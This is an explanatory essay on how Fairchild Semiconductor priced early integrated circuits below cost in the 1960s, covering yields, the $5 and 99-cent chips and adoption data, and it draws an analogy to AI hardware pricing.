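# The 1960s chip price cuts and AI hardware pricing: selling below cost to move down the learning curve

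## The first integrated circuits and what they cost

In the mid-1960s Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chipmaker, sold some of its integrated circuits for less than they cost to make, and a mass market followed. Makers of AI hardware might similarly price their processors below cost until higher volume brings the cost down. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what those early circuits were and why they cost so much.

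An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of transistors (small electrical switches or amplifiers) and other parts that a factory makes and wires together on one piece of silicon. Before chips, companies bought discrete components, such as transistors and resistors in separate packages, and their own workers wired them together. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild and co-invented the chip, thought this was roundabout. In the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History: Robert N. Noyce* (1975), he recalled that semiconductor firms already made transistors by the hundred on a single slice of silicon. They then cut the slice apart, hired women with tweezers to put each piece in a package with wires on it, and sold the packages to customers who joined the transistors up again. An integrated circuit leaves the transistors in place and adds the wiring on top.

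That saved labour, but the first buyers were more concerned that wiring caused breakdowns. The American B-58 bomber of the 1950s had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a 1965 Air Force Systems Command history of the Air Force's part in the work. Every component needed connections, and a circuit could fail at a joint even when each part had passed its test.

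### From wafer to working circuit

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory makes many circuits at once. Fairchild's first wafers for integrated circuits were three-quarters of an inch across, and the next ones about an inch. Workers printed a pattern on the wafer through a glass mask, etched openings along the pattern, and heated the wafer in a furnace so that an impurity such as boron soaked into the silicon through the openings, a step called diffusion. Several rounds of diffusion built up the transistors and resistors, and a final layer of metal connected them. Workers then sawed the wafer into individual circuits, called dies, tested them, and sealed the ones that worked in small metal cans.

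Most of the first integrated circuits didn't work. Four engineers from the original Fairchild project described their yield, the share of circuits started that work at the end, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Panel on the Development and Promotion of Fairchild Micrologic* (2007). A run was ten wafers, each with about 70 sites. Isy Haas, who tested the dies by hand, thought the first run had produced one good circuit. Later there were sometimes a couple per wafer. "Two percent yield was beyond our wildest dreams," said Jay Last, who led the group. Noyce remembered an average of perhaps half a good circuit per wafer on the more complicated types.

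The main problem was a furnace step. Transistors that share a piece of silicon need a barrier between them, or current leaks from one to the next. Fairchild made the barrier by diffusing boron deep into the wafer. This took about 20 hours, and its engineers were then struggling with even a 15-minute boron diffusion. The long heating pitted the surface and left the wafers very brittle. Masks were the other problem. A worker lined up each new pattern by wedging the wafer into the corner of a square frame, which was accurate to about 25 microns at best, and patterns landed in the wrong place "almost daily".

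Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments (TI), who built the first integrated circuit in 1958, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities* (Kilby, 2000), a widespread belief that yields would always be too low for profit, at a time when fewer than one in ten of all transistors manufactured worked properly. If each transistor has a 10% chance of working, and a circuit needs four of them, the chance that all four work is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. Last remembered researchers at Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, using this sort of multiplication to argue that integrated circuits were impossible. But multiplying the odds is only right if each part succeeds or fails independently. Haas spent much of 1960 measuring transistors from the same wafer and found that neighbours were very similar. Fairchild also knew what job each transistor would do in its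 circuit, so it didn't need every one to meet a specification written for all possible customers.

Low yield is expensive because a bad die uses up as much furnace time and labour as a good one. Suppose (these are invented round numbers) that a wafer costs $140 to process and has 70 sites. The cost of a good die is then

$140 ÷ (70 × yield).

At a 5% yield, the wafer gives 3.5 good dies on average, and each costs $40. At 50%, it gives 35, and each costs $4, though the wafer costs the same. With Last's 2% yield, a good die in this example would cost $100, and with Noyce's half a circuit per wafer, it would cost $280.

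Packaging and testing slightly weaken the effect of yield on cost. If the can, the wires and the final test add $2 to every good die, a tenfold rise in yield cuts the total cost sevenfold, from $42 to $6. Packaging makes up a growing share of the cost as yield improves.

By 1963 Fairchild could not keep up with orders, and a technician named Ed Porter suggested growing a fresh layer of silicon on the wafer, a technique called epitaxy that transistor makers had recently adopted. This eliminated a long diffusion step. Laws (2019), in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, puts the improvement in production yield at more than 25 times. For example, raising the yield from 2% to 50% would cut the cost of a die from $100 to $4 if the wafer cost stayed the same.

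### The $120 flip-flop

Fairchild Semiconductor was three and a half years old when it put its first chip on sale. Eight young scientists and engineers founded it in September 1957 after leaving William Shockley, the co-inventor of the transistor, because they could no longer stand his management. Fairchild Camera & Instrument, an East Coast company, put up $1.38 million (Laws, 2017, *Fairchild Semiconductor*) and later bought the firm outright. Noyce, a physicist, directed research and then became general manager in 1959. Gordon Moore, a chemist, took over research from him and is now better known for Moore's Law, his 1965 forecast about how many transistors would fit on a chip. He and Noyce left in 1968 to found Intel.

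TI, in Dallas, was much larger than Fairchild and had announced its "solid circuit" first, in March 1959. Kilby's design was hard to make in quantity because workers had to join its parts by hand with fine gold wires. Noyce's version connected the parts with metal lines printed on a layer of glass-like oxide, which another Fairchild founder, Jean Hoerni, had introduced to protect transistors. TI soon moved to printed connections too.

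TI's early circuits were expensive because they required handwork. The US Navy paid $1,000 each for 64 circuits of one custom type so that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could evaluate them for a missile computer. TI's first catalogue chip, a transistor flip-flop called the SN502, launched at $450, according to Hackaday.

Fairchild's first chip was also a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single binary digit. It had four transistors and five resistors. Fairchild launched it under the trade name Micrologic at a radio engineers' show in New York in March 1961, and charged $120 each in the small quantities customers bought for trials. Bob Norman, who designed the circuit, recalled an earlier price of $360. He had calculated that a computer cost $60 per transistor to build, not counting the transistors themselves, and multiplied that by six, the number of transistors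 he remembered the chip having. By his account, Fairchild quickly dropped that price.

Norman's pricing method started from what the customer would otherwise have spent and ignored what the chip cost Fairchild. Noyce argued for $120 in the same way. Electronic Design's *For Designers* (1961), a trade-press report from the month of the launch, reports that he called the chip a break-even item because an ordinary flip-flop cost about as much once a buyer counted components, assembly and design work. He meant that the customer would break even, and the remark doesn't show whether Fairchild made or lost money at $120.

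The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Computer History Museum's *1962*, a short history of the first uses of chips, which reports that early integrated circuits sold for many times the price of their discrete counterparts. Much of the gap probably comes from which costs each side counted. Norman gave two figures for the price of a transistor in those years, $5 to $10 and $15 to $20, and resistors cost 15 or 20 cents. The parts for a four-transistor flip-flop would therefore have cost about $20 to $80, well under the chip's $120. But Norman also counted $60 per transistor for building them into a computer, which adds $240 and makes the chip look cheap. That $60 figure came from small military machines, built to survive vibration and extreme temperatures. A company that could wire up four transistors on an ordinary circuit board for a few dollars had no reason to pay $120 for the chip.

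The first customers cared more about weight and reliability than price. Noyce said chips were too expensive to compete easily in television sets or commercial computers, but the military would "pay anything" to make its equipment smaller and lighter. The first chips were also rather slow, and each replaced only a handful of components. Norman sold to firms that built compact computers for aircraft and missiles, including AC Spark Plug, a General Motors division working on flight control. He called large commercial computer makers such as IBM and Univac a different world. Apollo, the American Moon programme, became the best-known buyer.

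Price wasn't the only obstacle. Circuit designers at the customers' firms saw the chips as doing their job for them. At one conference Norman asked an audience of hundreds who was ready to stop designing a new flip-flop for every project, and he thought three people stood up. A year later, he said, all but three stood. Fairchild's marketing manager, Tom Bay, told a meeting in the autumn of 1960 that the company should shut the project down. Transistors were selling very well, and his salesmen kept talking about chips they could not yet deliver.

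Sales began slowly. A company memo from December 1961 reported that Fairchild had sold half a million dollars' worth of integrated circuits, or roughly 5,000 at around $100 each. Early in 1962, MIT bought 100 Micrologic chips for $43.50 each. These were three-transistor logic gates, simpler than the flip-flop, so only part of the difference from $120 was a true fall in price. Noyce had forecast at the launch that Micrologic elements would cost about $8 in a few years, once Fairchild was making them in quantity.

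### Three meanings of "below cost"

Noyce's $8 figure shows why the phrase "selling below cost" needs some care. If Fairchild had charged $10 for a flip-flop in 1961, it would surely have lost money on each one, but the price would still have been above the cost it expected to reach. People also use "below cost" for a couple of other situations, and the consequences differ.

The invented factory can be extended to show them. A wafer still costs $140, and packaging and testing still cost $2. The firm now also has overheads of $50,000 a month, meaning the building, the engineers' salaries, the sales force and everything else it pays for however many circuits it makes. In an early month the yield is 5% and the factory makes 1,000 good circuits. In a later month it uses the same number of wafers, about 286, but the yield is 50% and it makes 10,000.

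| | Early month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5% | 50% |
| Good circuits | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafer cost per good circuit | $40 | $4 |
| Packaging and testing | $2 | $2 |
| Marginal cost | $42 | $6 |
| Overheads per good circuit | $50 | $5 |
| Unit cost | $92 | $11 |

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, which here means its share of a wafer plus its packaging. Unit cost is the total cost of a period's output divided by the number of good units, so it includes overheads.

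In the early month, a price of $30 is below marginal cost. The factory spends $42 to make each extra circuit, so it loses $12 on every extra sale. If only that month mattered, the factory would do better to refuse the order.

A price of $60 is also below cost if overheads are included, since the unit cost is then $92, but each sale still leaves $18 after paying for wafers and packaging. The firm has to pay its overheads anyway, so if its furnaces are idle and it has no better offer, it gains by accepting. It will still report a loss, and it can't keep selling at this price indefinitely unless its costs fall or it sells something else at a profit.

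**A price can be below today's cost but above the cost expected later.** The $30 price loses money on every circuit in the early month but earns $19 on each in the later month, after overheads. Economists call this learning-curve pricing, or forward pricing. The low price itself helps lower the cost, because it attracts the orders that let the factory practise. The firm is betting that the orders will come and that more output will bring the cost down. If the yield stays at 5%, the firm has sold at a loss.

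A price can fit more than one of these descriptions, and the $30 price fits all three. But a price of $8 would be below even the later month's cost of $11, so the firm would have to cut its costs below those in the table before that price made sense.

Accounts of the 1960s price cuts seldom specify which cost they mean. PBS's *Silicon Valley* (2013), a documentary about Noyce, shows him cutting the price of Fairchild's most popular chip to a dollar in the spring of 1965. That was less than a manufacturer would pay to buy and assemble the components, a comparison Noyce had made for the customer in 1961. It was also less than the chip cost Fairchild to make, which alarmed his colleagues, but the film gives no figure for that cost. Jack Yelverton, who worked at Fairchild, explains the decision in the film by noting that each additional unit brings the cost down a little, which suggests the relevant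 cost was the lower one expected at higher volume. His explanation leaves open whether a dollar covered the wafer and the packaging when Noyce announced the price.

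## How Fairchild cut its prices, 1963 to 1965

Before Fairchild sold a chip for a dollar, it sold a transistor to television makers for $1.05. Most American sets of the early 1960s received only channels 2 to 13, but a federal rule required every set made from the end of April 1964 to receive the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels as well. A UHF tuner needs an oscillator, a part that generates a steady signal, and few cheap parts could run at the required speed of close to a billion cycles a second.

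Jerry Sanders, later a founder of the chipmaker AMD, was then a Fairchild salesman in his twenties with orders to find consumer customers. He told the story in the Computer History Museum's *The Legacy of Fairchild* (2007), the transcript of a panel that included Moore. Fairchild already made a transistor fast enough for televisions, the 2N918, and sold it to the military for about $150. But RCA was offering television makers the nuvistor, a tiny vacuum tube in a metal case, for $1.05. To win their business, Fairchild had to match that price, a cut of more than 99%.

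Sanders reported this to Tom Bay, the marketing manager who had once wanted to shut down the chip project. Bay asked how many transistors the television makers would buy, and Sanders told him tens of millions, and eventually hundreds of millions. They went to see Noyce at home, and he asked what price they needed and told them to go ahead. Sanders doesn't mention anyone looking up what the transistor cost to make, and he admitted that as a marketing man he had no idea. But he had reasons to expect the cost to fall. The dies were tiny and getting smaller, the wafers were getting bigger, and workers in Hong Kong were going to put the transistors in plastic instead of metal cans.

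Sanders was speaking more than forty years later about a successful deal he had proposed, and he could date it only to 1963 or 1964. The outline of his account matches the trade press. Television Digest (1963) reported in January what tuner makers thought of using transistors as UHF oscillators. One company was already sending out samples of a transistor tuner, and another was designing one for later that year. A third expected the cost to be somewhat higher, and Isaac Blonder, the chairman of Blonder-Tongue, said good transistor tuners were available "but at a large price". So the obstacle Sanders remembered was real at the start of 1963, and set makers would have needed a cheap part before the rule took effect the following spring.

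It's harder to say whether Fairchild lost money at $1.05. The $150 was a military price, which covered much more than the transistor. For the space programmes, Sanders recalled, Fairchild had to supply a notebook of test readings with each device, and Moore joked that the paper outweighed the parts. The transistor itself may have cost a small fraction of $150 to make. Sanders was sure that people in manufacturing "went absolutely nuts" over the new price, which suggests it was below cost at the time. He also said the business was fantastically profitable in the end, and thought it had taught Fairchild how to produce in volume.

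### From $25 to $5

Fairchild could not have done the same with chips in 1961 or 1962, because it had hardly any to sell. Floyd Kvamme, who moderated the panel, had worked in Fairchild's chip marketing group. In his first week there, he attended a meeting about how to divide that week's output of the most complicated chip among customers. Fairchild had made seven, and he remembered a backlog of about 2,000. Mel Phelps, who worked in the same group, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Bipolar Digital Products* (2007) that "we priced 'em high when we couldn't make 'em" and that Fairchild was careful not to accept too many orders. A lower price would only have lengthened the backlog. Epitaxy, a process change that raised yields in 1963, gave Fairchild more chips to sell, and Kvamme credited it with making the later 99-cent chip possible.

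Fairchild cut the prices of some of its chips in the spring of 1964. On 4 May the local newspaper in Palo Alto ran a headline about the company's bid for the commercial market. Two weeks later *Integrated Circuit* (1964), a news item in the trade magazine *Electronics*, reported that Fairchild had cut some chip types from $25 to $5 and raised the question of whether a price war had broken out.

Noyce told the magazine that there were "too many people in the business" and that the time had come to "put up or shut up". He did not attribute the price cut to falling costs or new markets. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), a survey based on a questionnaire to manufacturers, put 1964 sales at $40 million. TI and Fairchild together had half of those sales, and Motorola and Westinghouse had close to 20%. About twenty other firms shared the remaining 30%, an average of around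 $600,000 each. A firm of that size had few sales over which to spread the cost of its engineers and furnaces, so an 80% price cut by one of the two leaders would have hurt it badly.

If Noyce meant the remark literally, Fairchild was trying to drive out weaker rivals. Economists call this predatory pricing, and in the textbook version the firm recovers its losses by raising prices once the rivals have gone. Fairchild's prices kept falling. The company may still have wanted to drive rivals out, but any later profit on these chips had to come from lower costs.

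Fairchild's competitors disagreed about whether a price war had begun. Clevite, which had bought Shockley's old company in 1960, declared that it had. Motorola's spokesman expected no price war. He said Motorola had been planning its own cut and Fairchild appeared to have beaten it by about a month. He also predicted that chip prices would fall towards those of circuits made from discrete components. He gave no figure for Motorola's planned price, so it may have been well above $5. Still, if a second large maker was about to cut prices that same spring, costs were probably falling across the industry, and the cut to $5 looks less like a gamble by Noyce alone.

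*Electronics* saw another sign of a price war in the number of computer makers starting to make their own circuits. IBM was making them for its new System/360 computers, and Sperry Rand's semiconductor division had a licence from Fairchild. RCA, Westinghouse and General Electric also had the means to make them. Independent chipmakers risked losing many of their best prospective customers, perhaps for good, since a company that has paid for its own factory will want to use it. This would have been a good reason to cut prices early, though Noyce didn't give it, at least to the magazine.

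### The dispute over rejects

Spokesmen for TI and Hughes Aircraft told *Electronics* that Fairchild was cutting prices to dump units that couldn't meet government specifications. Fairchild replied that its cheap "industrial" chips had the same characteristics as the military ones except for their operating temperature range. The industrial range was 15°C to 55°C, while military buyers commonly asked for −55°C to 125°C.

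TI had reason to belittle the cut. Noyce said in a 1975 interview with the IEEE History Center that supplying chips for the Minuteman missile had used up TI's entire capability for a couple of years and left the commercial market open to Fairchild. Noyce was a competitor, but if he was right, TI would not have welcomed a $5 chip.

Both descriptions could be true of the same chip. Circuits on the same wafer vary, and some that work well at room temperature fail in extreme cold or heat. Such a circuit is a military reject but a good industrial part. Fairchild had already done what TI and Hughes were accusing it of, but with transistors. Before the television deal, Sanders's job had been to sell consumer manufacturers green-painted transistors, which were rejects from the silver-can line. How many of the $5 chips were rejects is unknown. The supply of rejects was limited, so once commercial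 customers began ordering in large quantities, Fairchild would have had to start wafers specially for them.

It is hard to say what a chip costs when it comes from the same wafer as chips sold at a higher grade. In the invented factory's later month, a wafer costs $140 and yields 35 good circuits, and packaging and testing cost $2 a circuit. Suppose 14 of the 35 pass the military temperature test and 21 work only in the industrial range. If the accountants divide the wafer's cost equally, every circuit costs $4 plus $2, and Fairchild loses a dollar on each industrial chip it sells at $5. But suppose the factory started the wafer to fill a military order and would otherwise have thrown the 21 away. Then each industrial chip adds only $2 in costs, and selling it at $5 brings in $3 more than that. The factory's total costs are the same, but the military circuits now bear the wafer's whole cost,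 at $10 each plus packaging. Whether Fairchild sold below cost therefore depends on how many wafers it would have started without the industrial customers.

### Dating the one-dollar chip

People remember Fairchild's dollar price but disagree about when the company first charged it. Noyce himself, in the 1975 interview, thought it was "by 1963 or somewhere along in there". Bill Welling, who took over chip marketing in early 1964, said on the museum's panel about digital chips that it was 1964. *The Integrator* (2005), MIT Technology Review's review of Leslie Berlin's biography of Noyce, also places his decision to cut prices in 1964, though it gives no price. According to PBS, he announced the dollar price at an industry convention in the spring of 1965. In November 1965, Electronics World reported that Fairchild was selling its μL914, a pair of simple logic gates containing four transistors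 and six resistors, to manufacturers for 99 cents.

Noyce's date is almost certainly too early. A cut to $5 would not have been news in May 1964 if Fairchild had been selling similar chips for a dollar the year before. Welling also linked the 99-cent price to assembly in Hong Kong, and Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, cites trade-press reports from April and June 1963 about Fairchild setting up its new plant there. Noyce may have been thinking of the $1.05 transistor, which fits 1963, but that's a guess.

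It is harder to tell whether Fairchild announced the 99-cent price in 1964 or 1965. Around the middle of 1964, chipmakers were quoting about $3 for a simple gate to buyers who wanted nearly 100,000 of them late that year. In November 1965, Electronics World reported that what had cost $4 a year earlier could often be bought for a dollar. These reports suggest that a dollar was not yet the usual price at the end of 1964, and that the big fall came during the following year. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff*, from mid-April 1965, describes rising sales and falling prices as commercial uses spread, which is at least consistent with an announcement that spring. But Fairchild could have been ahead of the market, and Welling was in charge of marketing these chips, so a 99-cent price late in 1964 is possible.

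Fairchild probably cut its prices more than once. Berlin writes of "a series of drastic price cuts", which fits reports from the time better than a single bold decision does. Fairchild was charging $5 for some types by the middle of May 1964, and 99 cents for at least one by November 1965. People looking back decades later seem to have merged these cuts into one, which each of them placed at the step they remembered best.

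A merger like this would also explain why Noyce and Moore describe the dollar chip differently. In MIT Technology Review, Noyce puts its price below what customers were paying to buy the parts and solder them together. Moore puts it below the price of the parts alone. Electronics World estimated that a circuit like the μL914 cost $1.50 for the parts and about $6 finished. A $5 chip would therefore have fit Noyce's description, but only something like the 99-cent chip would have fit Moore's.

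The 99-cent price was for manufacturers. An experimenter would pay a distributor about $1.60 for a comparable chip, according to Gamma Electronics' *Using New Low-Cost Integrated Circuits*, an article from early 1966. By then six of the twenty or so major makers had widely distributed low-cost lines. Only simple circuits sold for a dollar. Electronics World forecast that the average chip price would fall from $20 in 1963 to a dollar in 1970.

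Even so, prices fell steeply. The $120 flip-flop of March 1961 also had four transistors. If the μL914 is a fair comparison, the price of a four-transistor chip fell by a factor of about 120 in under five years, halving roughly every eight months. At the launch, Noyce had forecast a price of about $8.

### The evidence that Fairchild lost money

The claim that Fairchild sold chips for less than they cost to make comes mainly from Moore. On the 2007 panel he recalled that engineers kept finding reasons not to use integrated circuits, and that Noyce responded by offering them for less than the components cost, which was "a lot less than it cost us to build them, too". In the PBS film he described the cut as a risk that "made us all gulp at the time". Moore ran research during those years and would have known the yields, so his account is good evidence.

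This is still a recollection from more than forty years later, and he gave no figure. Neither did Sanders, Yelverton or the makers of the film, and no cost sheet or memo from the time backs up any of them. Berlin notes that the parent company, Fairchild Camera & Instrument, never broke down its earnings by division, so its published accounts can't show whether the chips sold below cost. *Time* magazine estimated in 1965 that semiconductors brought in 98% of the parent's profits. That rules out a ruinous loss, but a division with very profitable transistors could have lost money on cheap chips without outsiders noticing.

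People inside the company may not have known the cost precisely either. Wilf Corrigan, who came to Fairchild from Motorola in 1968, told the 2007 panel that he couldn't get good cost data from the main plant in Mountain View. When he complained about this in Hong Kong, the plant manager there pulled from his desk the cost of a transistor made on the previous night's third shift. Corrigan arrived four years after the price cuts, when many of the managers had left, and the records may have been better under Noyce. But when people from Mountain View say the price was below cost, that may have been an educated guess.

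Sanders disputed Moore's point on the spot. "Those are start-up costs, Gordon," he said, and added that you had to pay them. He seems to have meant that the early chips bore the one-time expense of getting a new line going, such as spoiled runs, new masks and workers still learning the job. Moore was probably talking about what Fairchild was then spending on each chip, and Sanders about what it would spend once production settled down. Both could have been right, and the panel moved on without resolving the disagreement.

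Chip yields give a rough indication of which price cut is more likely to have lost money. On a wafer with 70 sites, the 2% yield of 1961 gave 1.4 good circuits on average, while the yield of about 50% implied by Laws's figure for epitaxy gives 35.

| | Price | Good circuits per wafer | Sales per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch in 1961 | $120 | 1.4 | $168 |
| Before the May 1964 cut | $25 | 35 | $875 |
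| After the May 1964 cut | $5 | 35 | $175 |
| The 99-cent chip | $0.99 | 35 | $35 |

The yields are remembered or estimated, they come from different circuits, and wafers were growing, so each figure could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Within that margin of error, a $5 chip still brought in about as much per wafer as the $120 chip had at its launch. The improvement in yield could have offset the whole price cut, so Fairchild may not have lost anything on a $5 chip, and a $25 price had come to leave a very comfortable margin.

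At 99 cents, a wafer brings in a fifth as much, about $35, which has to cover 35 packages as well as the wafer. To break even, Fairchild needed much bigger wafers or smaller dies, along with very cheap packaging. It was working on all of these, and Hong Kong was a large part of the plan, but they would have taken time. If Moore's memory is right, he was most likely thinking of the first months of the 99-cent price.

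PBS presents the dollar chip as a far-sighted bet by Noyce, but Welling describes it as routine marketing. The 99-cent chips belonged to the original Micrologic family, which used a type of circuit called resistor-transistor logic (RTL). Newer families were overtaking it, and by 1964, Welling said, RTL "didn't have any legs". His group moved assembly to Hong Kong, put the chips in plastic and cut the price, which gave the line "a little more traction". Cutting prices deeply was the group's "usual thing", and it did the same with another family when a rival was giving it trouble. Berlin also finds that Fairchild felt compelled to cut prices, because the market that Noyce and Moore had expected was slow to arrive.

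Some people did expect costs to fall. Sanders mentions this expectation repeatedly in his account of the transistor deal, and by the middle of 1964 Fairchild's yields had just risen enormously. But Fairchild had made more of these older chips than any other chip in its line, so it had already done much of the hard learning. Charging a dollar for a brand-new, more complicated chip would have been a much bigger risk.

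Any early losses were short-lived. PBS reports that demand soared, production costs plummeted, and Fairchild was soon making a healthy profit on commercial sales. *Wall Street Shocked Circuits*, a 1966 Time report on a plunge in Fairchild's shares, mentions a warning about electronics stocks that Argus Research had sent to 75 brokers and institutional investors the day before. Microcircuits had become cheaper to make, but manufacturers had not yet passed the savings on to their customers, and investors had suspected for weeks that another round of price cuts was coming and would reduce earnings. In its 1967 annual report, Fairchild's parent company told shareholders that the semiconductor business was still profitable, but that lower prices, among other things, had narrowed its margins.

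## Who bought the cheaper chips, and who paid for the losses

Before the price cuts, engineers who turned down integrated circuits usually gave technical reasons. Moore recalled some of them in the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Oral History Panel* (2007). Designers could measure a separate resistor with a meter, but they couldn't do that with a resistor inside a chip or test the chip's transistors one at a time. Customers who worried about reliability didn't want parts they couldn't inspect.

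Fairchild's salesmen first tried to win customers over by calculating their savings. Sanders remembered that Bob Graham, a marketing colleague, would add up what a customer spent on a circuit, including the wiring behind the circuit boards, and show how much the chip would save. Few customers acted on this. According to Sanders, chips "just didn't catch on" until they cost less than the loose parts on the customer's bill of materials, the priced list of what a manufacturer has to buy to build a product.

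### The 99-cent gate

For the loose parts of Fairchild's 99-cent chip, the μL914, Electronics World counted four reasonably good transistors at 30 cents each and six resistors at 5 cents:

(4 × $0.30) + (6 × $0.05) = $1.50.

Wiring and packaging the ten parts brought the total to about $6. The table sets three of Fairchild's chip prices against these two figures.

| Chip price | Against the finished circuit ($6) | Against the loose parts ($1.50) |
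|---|---|---|
| $25 (before May 1964) | $19 dearer | $23.50 dearer |
| $5 (from May 1964) | $1 cheaper | $3.50 dearer |
| $0.99 (by November 1965) | about $5 cheaper | 51 cents cheaper |

The first two rows are rough, since transistors cost more in 1964 and the $25 and $5 chips may have been different types.

At $5, a chip was already cheaper than the finished circuit it replaced, but only for customers who accepted Graham's estimate that wiring and packaging cost $4.50. The actual figure would have varied from factory to factory. A company with its own wiring staff would save the money only if it found them other work or let them go, and the engineer choosing the parts probably had no say in that. The $1.50 for parts was much harder to dispute because it came from suppliers' prices. At 99 cents, the chip cost less than the parts alone, so customers no longer had to accept Graham's estimate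 to see a saving.

The full saving was a little under $5, because the manufacturer still had to pay to mount the chip on a board. Fairchild believed that switching to chips could generally cut a manufacturer's costs to a fifth. For a $6 circuit, that would leave $1.20, or 99 cents for the chip and about 20 cents to install it.

The chip's price advantage over loose parts was small, though. If transistors had fallen from 30 cents to 17, the ten parts would have cost the same as the chip. Fairchild also sold transistors, and its own cuts were helping to lower their price, so chip prices had to keep falling to stay below the cost of the parts.

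Sanders had seen something similar with television sets. Set makers objected that transistors did one job in the receiver, automatic gain control, less well than a pentode, a type of vacuum tube. They dropped the objection when the transistor became cheaper than the tube.

Some customers held out for other reasons. Kvamme remembered asking the chief engineer at Zenith, the television maker, what price he needed for transistors, and learning that Fairchild was "competing with free". The tube companies gave Zenith the original tubes for free because they made their money on replacements. Seymour Cray, who designed Control Data's fastest computers, refused to use chips and wanted separate transistors. Corrigan thought Cray was right at the time, because no chip could match the speed of circuits built from separate transistors.

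In mid-1964, computer engineers disagreed about whether to use chips. Some wouldn't consider them at any price until a signal could pass through a gate in five billionths of a second. Others thought the existing speed would do if the price was low enough, so a price cut could win over only this second group.

### Who placed the orders

The cheap gates suited companies whose products repeated the same simple circuit many times. Electronics World gave computers, desk calculators, counters and digital voltmeters as examples. A company that wanted a custom chip might have to spend $10,000 or more on masks and other preparation, and it had to pay for new masks if it later wanted to change a resistor. If the chip saved $5 a circuit, the company would need 2,000 of them to recover the $10,000. Buyers of the μL914 avoided this expense because Fairchild spread it over all its customers.

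Scientific Data Systems, a young California computer company, was the first to sell a computer built with integrated circuits. It shipped the machine, the SDS 92, in 1964, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. The company was probably easier to persuade than most. According to Noyce, it and Control Data were among the first to use silicon transistors for computer logic, while others still used cheaper germanium.

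Larger computer makers adopted chips more slowly, or bought fewer than their size would suggest. In 1965, RCA was buying about $500,000 worth of chips from outside suppliers for its Spectra 70 computers. IBM made its own hybrid circuits, which combine separately made parts on one base, and didn't ship a computer with integrated circuits until 1969. Burroughs was a big success for Fairchild, but it adopted a newer chip family called complementary transistor logic, so the commercial market was not limited to the 99-cent gate. Sanders regretted that no other customer adopted that family.

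Hardly any chips went into consumer goods. Zenith's quarter-ounce hearing aid used a slightly altered version of a NASA satellite circuit, and hearing aids were still the main consumer use of chips in late 1965. Small size was worth little in a radio with a five-inch speaker or a television with a 19-inch tube. In October 1969, Business Week's *What is happening in the American integrated circuit industry* reported that chips were still too expensive for most home electronics.

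### Sales from 1962 to 1968

American sales of integrated circuits grew from $4 million in 1962 to $312 million in 1968. The yearly figures below come from a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton, as reprinted in *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in the industry. The column for other buyers is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Year | All sales ($m) | To the US government ($m) | To other buyers ($m) | Government share |
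|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government chip purchases, including chips that contractors put into missiles, spacecraft and other equipment for federal agencies, rose every year. The government's share fell only because other buyers' purchases grew much faster, accounting for about 70% of total growth between 1964 and 1968.

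The totals look roughly right. Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (April 1963) put 1962 chip sales at under $5 million. Business Week's 1968 figure, over $364 million, is higher than Tilton's.

Estimates of the government's share differ more. Tilton made his own for the first three years, including 85% for 1964, but Electronics World's trade survey for that year put the military's share at about 65%, industry's at 33% and consumer goods' at less than 2%. On sales of about $40 million, private buyers would have bought $6 million of chips by Tilton's estimate and $14 million by the survey's. The survey may have averaged the percentages that companies reported without weighting them by company size. Varo sold 90% of its chips to the military and Stewart-Warner sold 90% to industry, so a few small firms that sold mostly to industry could have greatly lowered the military's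 average share.

There is a similar gap for 1965. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, attributes 55% of the same $79 million to the government, against Tilton's 72%. He attributes 35% to computers, 9% to industry and 1% to consumer goods. A chip in a computer that the Air Force bought could be counted under either government or computers, which may explain some of the difference. By Mowery's figures, computers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the value of the chips that the government didn't buy.

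These sources agree that commercial sales were small before 1965 and large soon afterwards. The change came faster than Noyce expected. In June 1964, weeks after the cut to $5, he thought military and space programmes would take more than 95% of that year's chips, and perhaps as much as 55% even in 1970. By Tilton's figures, their share had fallen to 53% in 1966.

### How much of the growth came from price

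Price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought for a 1% change in price, roughly measures how strongly buyers responded. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut increases the quantity sold just enough to keep revenue the same. At an elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples the quantity and doubles the revenue.

The 1965 Air Force Systems Command history put 1964 sales at about two million circuits and forecast eight million for 1965 and 27 million for 1966. Dividing Tilton's dollar sales by these quantities gives an average price for each year.

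| Year | Sales ($m) | Circuits (millions) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 41 | 2 | about $20 |
| 1965 | 79 | 8 (forecast) | about $10 |
| 1966 | 148 | 27 (forecast) | about $5.50 |

The averages are far above 99 cents, because most of these chips went to the military, and many were more complicated than a gate.

From 1964 to 1965 the price halved and the quantity quadrupled, so the elasticity was about 2, as it was again from 1965 to 1966. Private buyers seem to have responded more strongly. If they paid the average price, they bought about 0.3 million chips in 1964 and 2.2 million in 1965, for an elasticity of nearly 3. But within 1964, according to the Air Force history, the industry's quarterly sales stayed fairly steady in dollars while the number of units shipped grew fourfold, for an elasticity of about 1.

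We can't tell from these numbers how much of the growth came from lower prices, because much else changed at the same time. Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that built the guidance system for the Minuteman II missile, bought $16 million worth of chips in 1965, a fifth of all sales. The Air Force wanted those chips because they were light, and would have bought many of them even at a higher price.

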